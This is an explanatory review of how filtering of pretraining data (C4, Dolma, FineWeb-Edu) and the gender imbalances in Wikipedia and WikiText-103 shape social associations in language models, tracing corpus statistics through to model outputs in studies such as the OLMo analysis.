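In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared these methods with C4's list. They took five samples of about 100,000 documents each from Common Crawl, found the names of people with Wikipedia pages, and looked up each person's gender and origin. Their "postcolonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

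| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, with Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, with pages popular on Reddit as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier remove women more often than men, while the quality classifiers remove men more often. Pornography explains part of the higher removal rate for women, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list to single sentences, whereas C4 deletes the whole page, so C4's actual losses would have been larger.

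Quality classifiers are also poor at removing abusive text. The Wikipedia-based classifier discarded 15% of the sentences but kept over 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

### What counts as quality

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied the best-known filter of this kind, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. They rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as reference texts. They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers with it and compared the scores with census data.

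Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's subject affected its score far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. News from unreliable outlets scored as high as news from reliable ones. A filter like this mostly selects for subject and formality, and it affects a social group to the extent that its members write about different subjects or in a different style.

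Lucy and colleagues found the same tendency among website owners. When they used a classifier with Wikipedia as its reference to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19% by those who used "mama", about twice the overall rate. When they kept only the top tenth, 31% of composers' pages remained. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored somewhat lower, but the relationship was weak, and a country's wealth made no significant difference.

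The result for mothers is compatible with the finding that quality filters favor women, because the two studies counted different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of women well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, while Lucy and colleagues looked at what ordinary website owners write. A filter can favor articles about actresses and still discard blogs about raising children.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, quality and toxicity filters on a large collection of web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, a surprising result that nobody has explained. The educational classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu seems to remove an especially large share of this text, since documents labeled African American are about a thirtieth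 as common in FineWeb-Edu as in FineWeb. That may be reasonable for a corpus meant to resemble textbooks, but a model trained only on such text would have very little everyday speech of any kind in its training data.

### Toxicity labels

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways that labeled training data can bias a toxicity classifier. People who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness when they label comments. And because many abusive comments attack minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in the toxic examples, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

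Xu and colleagues used comments labeled this way to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method had adjustable strength. At the strongest setting, the model's perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, compared with about three times for the original model.

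None of these methods filters a pretraining corpus. The closest is further training on comments labeled harmless, which the researchers expect to make a model forget minority dialects as well as abuse. The experiments are good evidence that the labels are biased, but weaker evidence about the effects of using them to filter web pages. Dolma's toxicity classifier was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit that also supplied Xu and colleagues' data, so it may well have a similar bias.

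### The case for filtering

Raffel and colleagues pretrained a model on a version of C4 without the cleaning rules, and it did worse than models trained on the other corpora in every task they tried. This is a strong argument for cleaning in general, but it is little evidence for or against the banned-word rule, because they dropped all the rules at once.

More recent work weakens the case for strict filters. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help because they discard the worst pages, and that the pages they keep don't especially resemble the reference texts. One classifier had learned to favor short texts because its reference texts were short. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested loosely filtered text and concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data. If most of the benefit comes from removing obvious junk,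 developers can use a lenient threshold and lose fewer legitimate pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduced a corpus of openly licensed text, used a lenient threshold for its web page quality classifier, although it also filtered for toxicity.

A better argument for the word list is that restoring the deleted pages could easily strengthen a model's association between lesbians and sex. In the hand check, most of the deleted pages containing "lesbian" were sexual or offensive, so restoring them all would bring back more pornography than articles about marriage law. Deas and colleagues also found that stereotyping texts were more common in the version of C4 made without the list, though their readers hardly agreed on which texts were stereotyping. Nobody has compared how C4 portrays gay people with and without the list, so it is unknown whether the list made the overall portrayal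 better or worse.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering with lists of banned words, because hateful text often contains no banned word and harmless text often does. An alternative is to judge each passage in context, but people disagree about those judgments too. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web text is probably lower. The students wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the ads treated women as merchandise, but to keep others because deleting them would make sex workers invisible.

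Outsiders can argue about the effects of C4's filters because the filters are public. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 described no method for removing harmful text before pretraining.

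## How Wikipedia, the source of WikiText-103, describes social groups

Wikipedia's descriptions of social groups reach language models through WikiText-103, C4 and the quality filters that use Wikipedia as a reference. Wikipedia's rules require a neutral point of view, and researchers who study it look more for subtle imbalances than for insults. Women may be less visible than men because fewer of them have articles, because editors word those articles differently, or because the books and newspapers that editors rely on contain less about women. A model trained on the text is exposed to the combined result of any such causes.

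Nearly all the research concerns gender, and most of it covers English Wikipedia as a whole.

### The articles in WikiText-103

Merity and colleagues did not try to balance the subjects of the Good and Featured articles they used. An article can earn either rating only if enough published sources exist and a volunteer cares enough to prepare it for review. Both conditions probably favor men, since most Wikipedia editors are men and older sources cover men more, but that is an inference. There seems to be no published count of the women among WikiText-103's biographies, and no full audit of how the corpus describes any group.

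The study closest to this topic is *Investigating the Gender Pronoun Gap in Wikipedia*, from the University of California, San Diego. Huq, Shaw and colleagues (2019) summarize it in *Special issue on gender gap and gender bias research*. The researchers compared how often "he" and "she" occur in each of 25,951 Good and Featured articles from WikiText (roughly nine-tenths of those in WikiText-103) and each of 463,820 Wikipedia articles with at least 20 views a day. Articles with more "he" outnumbered those with more "she" in both sets, and the skew was worse among the Good and Featured articles.

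The researchers suggest that the review process adds bias, but their numbers don't establish this, because the Good and Featured set also had fewer articles in which the two counts were equal. Such articles tend to be about abstract or technical subjects. An article about a theorem, for example, may use neither pronoun. If fewer of these articles pass review, the share of "he" articles rises even when reviewers treat biographies of women and men identically. Comparing women's share of the biographies in each set would be a better test.

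The study also found a cluster of "she"-heavy articles about battleships, which naval writers call "she", so a pronoun count overstates how much of this text is about women. Articles about female athletes were much rarer than those about male athletes. Music articles also leaned toward "he", but the "he" and "she" articles used very similar vocabulary.

### Gendered words in WikiText-2

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, looked at individual words in WikiText-2, which has the same validation and test articles as WikiText-103 but only 600 training articles, with about 2% as many tokens. They collected the words that appeared within ten places of a female word, such as "she" or "actress", or a male word.

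Let $s_f(w)$ be the share of the text around female words that consists of the word $w$, and let $p_f$ be the share of the whole corpus that consists of female words. With $s_m(w)$ and $p_m$ as the male equivalents, the score is

$$\text{bias}(w) = \log \frac{s_f(w)/p_f}{s_m(w)/p_m}.$$

Positive scores are meant to indicate a female association and negative scores a male one. "Manager" scored −1.58, "ambassador" −0.76 and "students" −0.60, while "parents" scored 0.51, "performances" 0.79 and "producers" 1.04. The average absolute score was 0.80, a factor of about 2.2 if the logarithms are natural. The comparable averages were 0.83 for the Penn Treebank and 0.72 for a sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

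These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Because the formula divides by $p_f$ and $p_m$, a neutral word doesn't score zero when male words are more common overall. If male words are twice as common, a word that takes up the same share of the text around each gender scores 0.69, so the 0.51 for "parents" might not reflect a female association.

Chance also inflates the average. A rare word that occurs three times near male words and once near female words gets a large score, and a corpus of two million tokens has many rare words. Bordia and Bowman don't report a baseline from shuffled text, which would show how much of the 0.80 is noise. Because the corpus has only 600 articles, a few biographies of football or baseball managers could account for the score of "manager".

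The WikiText-2 word lists also have odd entries. Lowercase "wife" counts as a male word and "husband" as a female one, perhaps because a wife usually appears in text about her husband. "Zenobia", the name of an ancient queen, scored only 0.05, presumably because the text around her name mentions many men. The study shows that gendered contexts exist in WikiText, but it can't support a ranking of corpora or a claim about any particular occupation.

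### Pronouns and jobs in the whole encyclopedia

Counts from all of Wikipedia cover far more text. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) counted the sentences in four corpora that contain any form of "he", "she" or "they". They then counted how many of those sentences also name an occupation held mostly by men or mostly by women, according to US labor statistics.

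In Wikipedia, 16.3 million sentences had a male pronoun and 4.8 million had a female one. Male-dominated jobs appeared in 3.26% of the "he" sentences and 1.90% of the "she" sentences. Female-dominated jobs appeared in 3.39% of each.

As expected, women appear less often than men with male-dominated jobs, but men appear just as often as women with female-dominated jobs. This is probably because the female-dominated list includes writers, editors and secretaries, and Wikipedia has many articles about male writers and secretaries of state.

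The table shows the rate of male-dominated jobs divided by the rate of female-dominated jobs for each pronoun, calculated from Tan and Celis's counts. The last column is the "he" figure divided by the "she" figure, which would be 1 if jobs and pronouns were unrelated.

| Corpus | "He" sentences per "she" sentence | Male to female jobs, "he" | Male to female jobs, "she" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
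| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| BooksCorpus (mostly fiction) | 1.4 | 2.13 | 1.14 | 1.9 |
| WebText (partial release) | 3.1 | 2.08 | 0.89 | 2.3 |
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark (news) | 3.3 | 2.24 | 0.93 | 2.4 |

Wikipedia has the most lopsided gender split in pronouns of the four corpora but the weakest link between pronouns and stereotypical jobs, so a corpus can be bad on one measure of gender bias and comparatively good on another. The job counts are crude, since "She married a lawyer" counts as a woman appearing with a male-dominated job.

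"They" is less common than "he" in Wikipedia. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias tests for language models, likewise found that "they" appears in the most documents in most corpora but not in English Wikipedia. It attributes this to Wikipedia mostly referring to specific people, whom editors call "he" or "she".

### Who gets an article

On June 20, 2026, 435,186 of English Wikipedia's 2,135,812 biographies (20.38%) were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who have been writing missing articles about women since 2015. In May 2024, the group had counted 397,049 out of 2,002,736. Women therefore account for roughly 29% of the biographies added between the two dates, though the group may have counted slightly differently each time. New biographies are more balanced than old ones, but the old ones are so numerous that the overall share has barely changed.

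A woman's chances of having a Wikipedia article, compared with a similar man's, depend on the profession and the year. Adams, Brückner and Naslund matched nearly 3,000 sociologists at leading US universities to the Wikipedia articles that existed in October 2016. According to Huq and colleagues, Adams and coauthors found that women and nonwhite scholars were less likely to have an article than white or male colleagues with similar seniority and citations.

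Among US biology professors, the gap has since reversed. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men. Men were significantly more likely to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but by 2024 women were 25% more likely to have one. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* gives the rates as 9.36% for women and 7.47% for men. The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations and shorter careers than the men with biographies, which suggests that the bar is now higher for men in this field.

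Campaigns by editors explain much of the change. Members of Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, which Bayer and Czarking0 also review, found that women in science and engineering were more likely than men to have an article in the German Wikipedia, but found no difference in other fields.

WikiText-103 and C4 both predate much of this progress, so a model that uses them gets an older, less corrected Wikipedia.

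Biographies of women may also be more likely to be deleted. Tripodi argues in *Ms. Categorized* that editors apply Wikipedia's "notability" standard more strictly to women. Between January 2017 and February 2020, women's share of biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25%, but over 25% of the biographies nominated for deletion each month were about women.

The Signpost (2021), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, criticized the statistics and compared them with a case at Berkeley, where an apparent bias against women applicants mostly disappeared once researchers looked at each department separately. Something similar is plausible here, because new articles and articles about living people are more often about women. If these articles are also nominated more often, women will be overrepresented among nominations without any bias against them. One analysis that Huq and colleagues list found that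 women made up 23% of deleted biographies, almost exactly their share of biographies of living people. The sociology study found no difference in deletion rates either. The evidence for a gender gap in who gets an article is much stronger than the evidence that deletion causes it.

### How much of the gap comes from history

An encyclopedia of notable people would contain more men than women even if its editors were fair, because for most of history women could not hold the positions that made people notable. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, tried to estimate how many women to expect by using Wikipedia editors' lists of the subjects most important to cover. Women are 8.2% of the people on a list of 1,000 subjects, 10.2% on a list of 10,000, and 16.8% on a list of 50,000.

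The share of women rises as the lists get longer, and it would reach about 50% if an encyclopedia covered everyone who ever lived. Koren drew a curve between these points and concluded that in an encyclopedia with about two million biographies, roughly 25% should be about women. On that estimate, history accounts for most of the gap between Wikipedia's share and 50%, and Wikipedia's share is about five points below the expected 25%.

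Koren rightly calls the extrapolation "rather pseudo-scientific". The lists come from the same editors whose judgment is in question, so any bias in whom they consider important lowers the target. The curve between 14,645 people and 117 billion is also a guess. Still, the argument is a fair reply to anyone who treats 50% as the obvious standard. The appropriate figure for WikiText-103 may well be lower than 25%, because it contains under 30,000 articles. Koren's curve would predict well under 20% women if Good and Featured articles were about the most important people, but volunteers also choose what to work on for reasons other than importance.

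### Subjects other than people

The imbalance extends beyond biographies. Wikipedia covered 84.1% of topics from US men's magazines and 67.6% of those from US women's magazines, according to a comparison cited by Huq and colleagues.

Falenska and Çetinoğlu (2021), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Wikipedia*, studied articles with words such as "women" or "male" in their titles. Only about half had a counterpart whose title named the other gender, and most of the rest concerned sports and social issues. An article called "women's national football team" counts as having no counterpart if the article about the men's team is called just "national football team". Some counterparts are missing because the article doesn't exist, but others are missing because of a habit of labeling women and leaving men as the default. A model could learn from this habit that a football team consists of men unless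 the text says otherwise.

### Comparing like with like

Studies from the 2010s reported differences between Wikipedia's articles about women and men. *Mind the GAP* (2018), which introduced a set of pronoun puzzles taken from Wikipedia, summarizes three of them. Women's biographies were more likely to mention marriage or divorce, men's contained more positive abstract terms, and articles about women were less central in the network of links.

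Raw comparisons like these mix up gender and occupation. The most typical words in men's biographies used to be "footballer", "baseball" and "league", simply because Wikipedia has so many articles about male athletes. Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, developed a way to separate the two. They started with 444,045 English articles about living people, leaving out very short ones. For gender, the method works like this:

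1. Take a woman's biography and list the categories that editors have assigned to it, such as "American short story writers".
2. Score every man's biography by the categories it shares with hers, giving rare categories more weight. Sharing "American short story writers" counts for much more than sharing "Living people".
3. Adjust for the number of categories $n$ in the man's article, because an article with many categories will share some by luck. Dividing by $n$ would overcorrect and favor sparse articles, so the method divides by $0.7 \times 9.3 + 0.3n$, where 9.3 is the average number of categories. An article with 30 categories then has a divisor only about twice as large as one with 3.
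4. Keep the man with the highest score, or drop the woman from the study if the two share fewer than two categories.
5. Compare the two sets of articles pair by pair.

Field and colleagues tested the method on random sets of articles, where no bias should appear, and confirmed that it matched them with similar articles. They also used it to study race. Editors write "African American United States senators" but not "White Governors of Texas", so whiteness goes unlabeled, much as men's football does. The comparison group was therefore articles about Americans that editors hadn't placed in any category indicating a race other than white. The researchers estimated that about 90% of the people in this group were white.

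After matching, sports terms disappeared from the top of the men's list, leaving words such as "himself" and "wife". Before matching, articles about racial minorities were longer on average, but matching removed or reversed this difference.

| Group | Average words before matching (group / others) | Average words after matching (group / others) |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 / 711 | 943 / 959 |
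| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 / 711 | 1,017 / 1,027 |
| Asian American | 738 / 711 | 792 / 854 |

Only the last difference after matching is statistically significant.

In Field and colleagues' 64,828 matched pairs, articles about women were shorter than those about men, at 669 words against 792, and existed in fewer languages (5.4 against 6.1). (The researchers grouped transgender people separately, so "women" here excludes transgender women.) The women's articles also had fewer edits, 126 against 147, which the researchers take as a sign that these articles need more attention. But the women's articles were a year and a half newer on average, and dividing the average edits by the average age gives about 1.14 edits a month for both groups. The lower edit count may therefore just reflect age, and some of the difference in length may too. Earlier studies had found women's articles longer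 than men's, and in the 2026 census of biologists, women's biographies were longer than those of men with the same citation record.

Other differences were large but were based on few articles. "Personal Life" sections made up 8.5% of the average article about a non-binary person and 2.7% of the average matched article, across 127 pairs. For transgender women, the figures were 7.3% and 1.9%, across 134 pairs. These sections often discuss the person's gender identity, as does much of FineWeb's text about non-binary people.

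Articles about African American women were available in more languages than articles about comparable men in the mostly white group, but in 1.3 fewer languages, on average, than articles about comparable women in that group. Studying all women together, without separating them by race, would have hidden this difference between the two groups of women.

Matching excluded about 40% of the women's biographies because they had no good enough match, and these are probably the women whose careers least resemble men's. If editors categorize women differently, that difference carries over into the matching. The sample also contains only living people, while WikiText-103 includes many historical figures.

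Comparing matched biographies shows whether editors write differently about similar people, but language models train on unmatched biographies. If most athletes in the text are men, a model learns to associate sports with men, even if editors write about female athletes exactly as they would about men. Raw counts are therefore a better guide to what a model could absorb, while matched counts better show what editors could fix by rewriting.

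### What remains in the wording

A program that ignores names, pronouns and occupations could tell women's biographies from men's only if editors worded them differently. *Wikigender* (Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés, 2022) tried a version of this test on the opening sections of 187,698 biographies, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. Using only common adjectives, the program guessed the person's gender correctly 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When it also used nouns, it was correct 62.9% of the time.

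The adjectives differ, but a reader who saw only them could hardly tell whether they described a man or a woman. Some of the remaining difference still reflects occupation. The most "male" adjectives included "offensive" and "defensive", which the researchers' sentiment lexicon rates as negative. In sports biographies these words mostly name playing positions, so the finding that men attract more negative adjectives probably means little. "Beautiful" and "romantic" for women, and the noun "marriage", are harder to attribute to occupation.

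Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, used software to find events, instead of single words, in the career and personal-life sections of celebrities' Wikipedia articles. They found that the articles tend to mix personal events into accounts of women's careers but not men's. This fits the older results on marriage. Editors can correct this skew themselves by moving events such as weddings to the personal-life section, where a man's would go.

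In a large study in *Nature*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found Wikipedia's text close to gender-neutral. They placed social categories such as "nurse" and "banker" on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), based on the words around them. Between 54% and 59% of the categories leaned male in Wikipedia's text, with an average strength below 0.06, compared with 80% in its images.

Bri and Bayer, in *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, noticed that the study's text figure came from Wikipedia combined with a news archive that was apparently about three times as large. Even if the text had come only from Wikipedia, the average would be weak evidence of neutrality, because a strongly female "nurse" and a strongly male "mechanic" cancel out. The average does suggest that Wikipedia's text has less of an overall male tilt than its pictures, and neither C4 nor WikiText-103 contains pictures.

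Correction projects have had less effect on the links between articles. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* reports that a reader who follows links from a random article is much less likely to reach a female artist than a male one. Articles written in campaigns to cover women also had fewer infoboxes, the summary panels that help link related pages. WikiText-103 is plain text, so it doesn't include the links. But a link usually marks a place where one article mentions another's subject, so few links to women probably means few mentions of them outside their own biographies.

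Dhamala and colleagues (2021) compared Wikipedia and language models more directly with BOLD, a test made of 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and groups, sorted by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The researchers had three models of the time continue each opening, then scored the continuations and Wikipedia's own text for qualities such as sentiment and toxicity. Most of the models showed more bias than Wikipedia in all five areas, so a model can evidently finish a Wikipedia sentence with a stronger stereotype than Wikipedia's editors did. The comparison shows only that the models were worse, so it doesn't establish that Wikipedia's text is neutral.

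## How associations in training text show up in a model's outputs

The C4 study compared the text with UnifiedQA's answers for only two ethnic groups, which is too few to tell whether a model's associations follow its corpus. Occupations make a better test because there are hundreds of them and government statistics show who holds each job. Most research that traces an association from a corpus to a model's output is therefore about gender and work.

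### From counts to probabilities

Suppose a corpus contains the following sentence openings, each followed by a pronoun. The numbers are invented.

| Opening | Followed by "she" | Followed by "he" | Probability of "she" | Probability of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said | 700 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The plumber said | 10 | 190 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The phlebotomist said | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

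The last two columns are conditional probabilities, each count divided by its row total. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, predicts the next word from tables like this one, which record what followed the previous few words. If it uses only one previous word, "said", it pools all three rows and gives "she" a probability of 711/1,201, or 59%, for both nurses and plumbers. If it uses two, it gives nurses and plumbers separate probabilities. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) reports that bias in n-gram models depends heavily on how many previous words they use, while transformers, the design behind today's language models, are more robust.

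Training pushes a model to learn the association because doing so improves its predictions. A model that ignored the occupation and split its probability evenly between the pronouns would have an average score (the negative logarithm from the earlier example, where lower is better) of 0.69 per pronoun. Using the shares in the table lowers the score to 0.61 for nurses and 0.20 for plumbers. Over the whole corpus, this reduces the total score more for the 200 sentences about plumbers than for the 1,000 about nurses, because the plumbers' split is much less even.

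If a corpus mentions a phlebotomist, someone who draws blood, in only one sentence, and that phlebotomist is a woman, a model based only on word counts will predict that every phlebotomist is a woman. A neural network also draws on what it learned about similar words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. "Phlebotomist" appears near "blood", "patient" and "clinic", as "nurse" does, so the network's prediction will partly reflect what it learned about nurses. A model can therefore have a strong gender association for a job that its corpus hardly mentions, and an auditor who searches the corpus for that job won't find the cause.

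### From probabilities to words

Suppose the model has learned the 70:30 pronoun split in the nurse row exactly. A system that always picks the most probable word will write "she" every time, so the split becomes 100:0 in the output. If the system samples, drawing each pronoun at random according to the model's probabilities, it writes "she" about 70% of the time, as in the training text.

Many systems use a setting called temperature, $T$, to choose something in between. It changes each probability $p_i$ to

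$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

| How the system chooses | "She" | "He" |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable word | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |

Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable words whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%. The system can still write either pronoun for the nurse. For the plumber, "he" has a probability of 95%, so the system never writes "she", although one plumber in 20 in the corpus was a woman.

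These settings can make an association stronger in a model's outputs than in its training text, even if the model learned that text perfectly. Researchers who find amplification therefore have to rule out these settings before attributing it to training.

### From Dolma to OLMo

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the outputs of OLMo 7B, an open model, with its training data, 2.46 trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents and searched the sentences that named the occupation for gendered words such as "she", "him" and "husband".

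They then had three versions of the model write about the same occupations. The first was the base model. The second, called SFT for supervised fine-tuning, was trained further on examples of instructions and good answers. The third, called Instruct, was also trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Each version answered 23 prompts per occupation 50 times under four sampling settings. That comes to about 3 million outputs, although the researchers report over 16 million.

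To score a corpus or a model, they used a measure called stereotypical association (STA). For an occupation $o$ in the list of occupations $\mathcal{O}$, let $f_o$ and $m_o$ be the female and male shares of the gendered words found with it. The score is the average distance from an even split:

$$\text{STA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|f_o - 0.5| + |m_o - 0.5|\big).$$

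"Homemaker" was the most female occupation in Dolma, at 84.8%. Its distance from an even split was $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.848 - 0.5| + |0.152 - 0.5|) = 0.348$, out of a possible 0.5. The average distance in Dolma was 0.25, equivalent to a 75:25 split toward either gender.

Most of the 220 occupations appeared more often with male words. The 28 that appeared more often with female words were mostly jobs in care, housekeeping and support. Dolma underrepresents women in most occupations compared with US labor statistics, so the text exaggerates an existing imbalance.

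A low score for a whole sector of the economy doesn't mean that its jobs are free of stereotypes. Dolma's score for cleaning, a group of four occupations that includes homemakers, is 0.02. If this were an average of the four distances, homemakers alone would bring it to almost 0.09. Female-leaning and male-leaning jobs in the sector have apparently canceled out.

A gendered word near an occupation may refer to someone other than the worker, a problem that also affects Tan and Celis's Wikipedia counts. For example, "The nanny picked him up from school" counts as evidence of a male nanny. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts containing both male and female words, which removes some of these errors but not this one. Some of their search terms are also ambiguous, because "baker" and "fisher" can be surnames and a "driver" can be software.

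### What the base model added

| | Dolma | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average STA | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Women's share compared with Dolma, all sectors (percentage points) | | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Construction | | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Cleaning | | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |

The base model's average of 0.35 corresponds to an 85:15 split, so its output was considerably more lopsided than its training text. Thaler and colleagues describe the two as strongly correlated, meaning that occupations with more female words in Dolma also tended to have more in the output.

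Sampling settings don't seem to account for the increase. Together with prompt type (neutral, positive or negative), they explained only about 2% of the variation in the base model's gender shares. Such a small effect is plausible because all four settings used random sampling, and none favored likely words as strongly as always choosing the most likely word would have.

The researchers call the increase amplification, but women's share fell in every sector except cleaning, so the base model seems to have a general tilt toward men on top of any exaggeration. Exaggeration alone would have moved each sector further in the direction it already leaned. Construction and cleaning fit this pattern, but personal care, which leans female in Dolma, moved 5.6 points toward men.

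Some of the apparent amplification could also come from how it is measured. Many sentences in Dolma mention people other than the worker, such as the boy collected by the nanny, and counting them pulls every occupation's gender ratio toward the corpus average. A prompt such as "On a typical day, the plumber" keeps the output focused on one worker. The output would then look more stereotyped than the corpus even if the model had learned the corpus exactly. Checking by hand who the pronouns refer to in both sets of text would show how large this effect is.

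A correlation between a model's outputs and Dolma does not show that Dolma caused the association. Nurses are mostly women in Dolma, in other English corpora and in hospitals, so the outputs of a model trained on another corpus would probably correlate with Dolma too. Showing that Dolma was the cause would require changing its text and retraining the model.

### What instruction tuning changed

After instruction tuning, the imbalance reversed, and women became the majority in most occupations in the Instruct model's output. STA scores don't reflect the direction of an imbalance, so Instruct and Dolma both score 0.25, although Dolma leans heavily male and Instruct leans female.

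The familiar gender pattern across occupations partly remained. Instruct raised women's share by 52 points in the sciences but only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. Its fictional characters would include many female engineers but still very few female mechanics. Thaler and colleagues conclude that tuning improved how often women appear but did not remove the division between men's and women's jobs. They found a weaker correlation with Dolma for the tuned models than for the base model, which suggests that the later training introduced its own associations.

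Part of the reversal may come from the prompts. The base model continued sentence fragments, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe the profile of a person who works as a plumber." A request for a profile invites the model to invent a named character, unlike a fragment about "the plumber." Since no version received both kinds of prompt, it isn't possible to say how much of the 27 points is due to tuning.

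### Two experiments with Wikipedia text

Earlier researchers trained small models on Wikipedia text, which let them observe associations as they formed. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues trained a model on about 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia, a different selection from WikiText-103 and slightly smaller. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary. The researchers saved copies of it during 40 passes through the text and measured how strongly it associated 54 occupations with women or men.

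Early in training, the best predictor of an occupation's bias was how often the word appeared in the training text. "Nurse" occurred 783 times and "receptionist" 66 times. The model came to associate both words strongly with women, but it did so earlier for "nurse". Later in training, frequency mattered less, and a better predictor was how much more often the occupation appeared within 35 tokens of male words than of female words, after allowing for how common those words are.

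The model's final associations also had a correlation of about 0.4 with the actual share of women and men in each job, which it could have learned only from the text. The simple word counts had a correlation of 0.33 with the same labor statistics. With only 54 occupations, this difference could easily be chance, though van der Wal and colleagues think the model uses richer patterns in Wikipedia than the counts capture.

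The researchers found that the model stored gender unevenly. Using just one number from each word's embedding, they could distinguish female words from male ones about 90% of the time, compared with about 93% using the whole embedding. That number mostly marked words as female, while information about maleness was spread across the others. The researchers connect this to the habit of treating men as the default, which also appears in Wikipedia's article titles.

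Erasing the main gender direction from the model's embeddings once sharply reduced their female bias but increased their male bias. After three rounds, both were lower, the model's bias on a sentence-comparison test had also fallen, and it still predicted text almost as well as before. The experiment is good evidence that the stored associations cause the biased behavior, but it doesn't identify which sentences in Wikipedia created them.

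*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a DeepMind experiment on two models, one trained on WikiText-103 and the other on 40 gigabytes of news. The researchers changed a single word in a prompt, such as a country, an occupation or a person's name, and had the model write many continuations of each version. A classifier scored the sentiment of every continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

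To compare two prompts, they used the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores. For every threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, it takes the share of each prompt's continuations that score above $\tau$, and it averages the differences:

$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\big|P(S > \tau) - P(\tilde S > \tau)\big|,$$

where $S$ and $\tilde S$ are the scores for the two prompts. Suppose half the continuations about bakers score 0.8 and half score 0.4, while half of those about accountants score 0.6 and half 0.4. The shares differ only for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, where 50% of the baker texts are above the threshold and none of the accountant texts are. The distance is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. In a real example with GPT-2, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a/an …, and we" for each of these jobs. The baker texts were more positive, and the distance was 0.13.

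Huang and colleagues found considerable bias of this kind in both the Wikipedia model and the news model. The Wikipedia model had learned English only from WikiText-103, so whatever it associated with a country or a job came from those 28,475 articles. Even carefully edited text can therefore produce a model whose tone depends on whom it is writing about.

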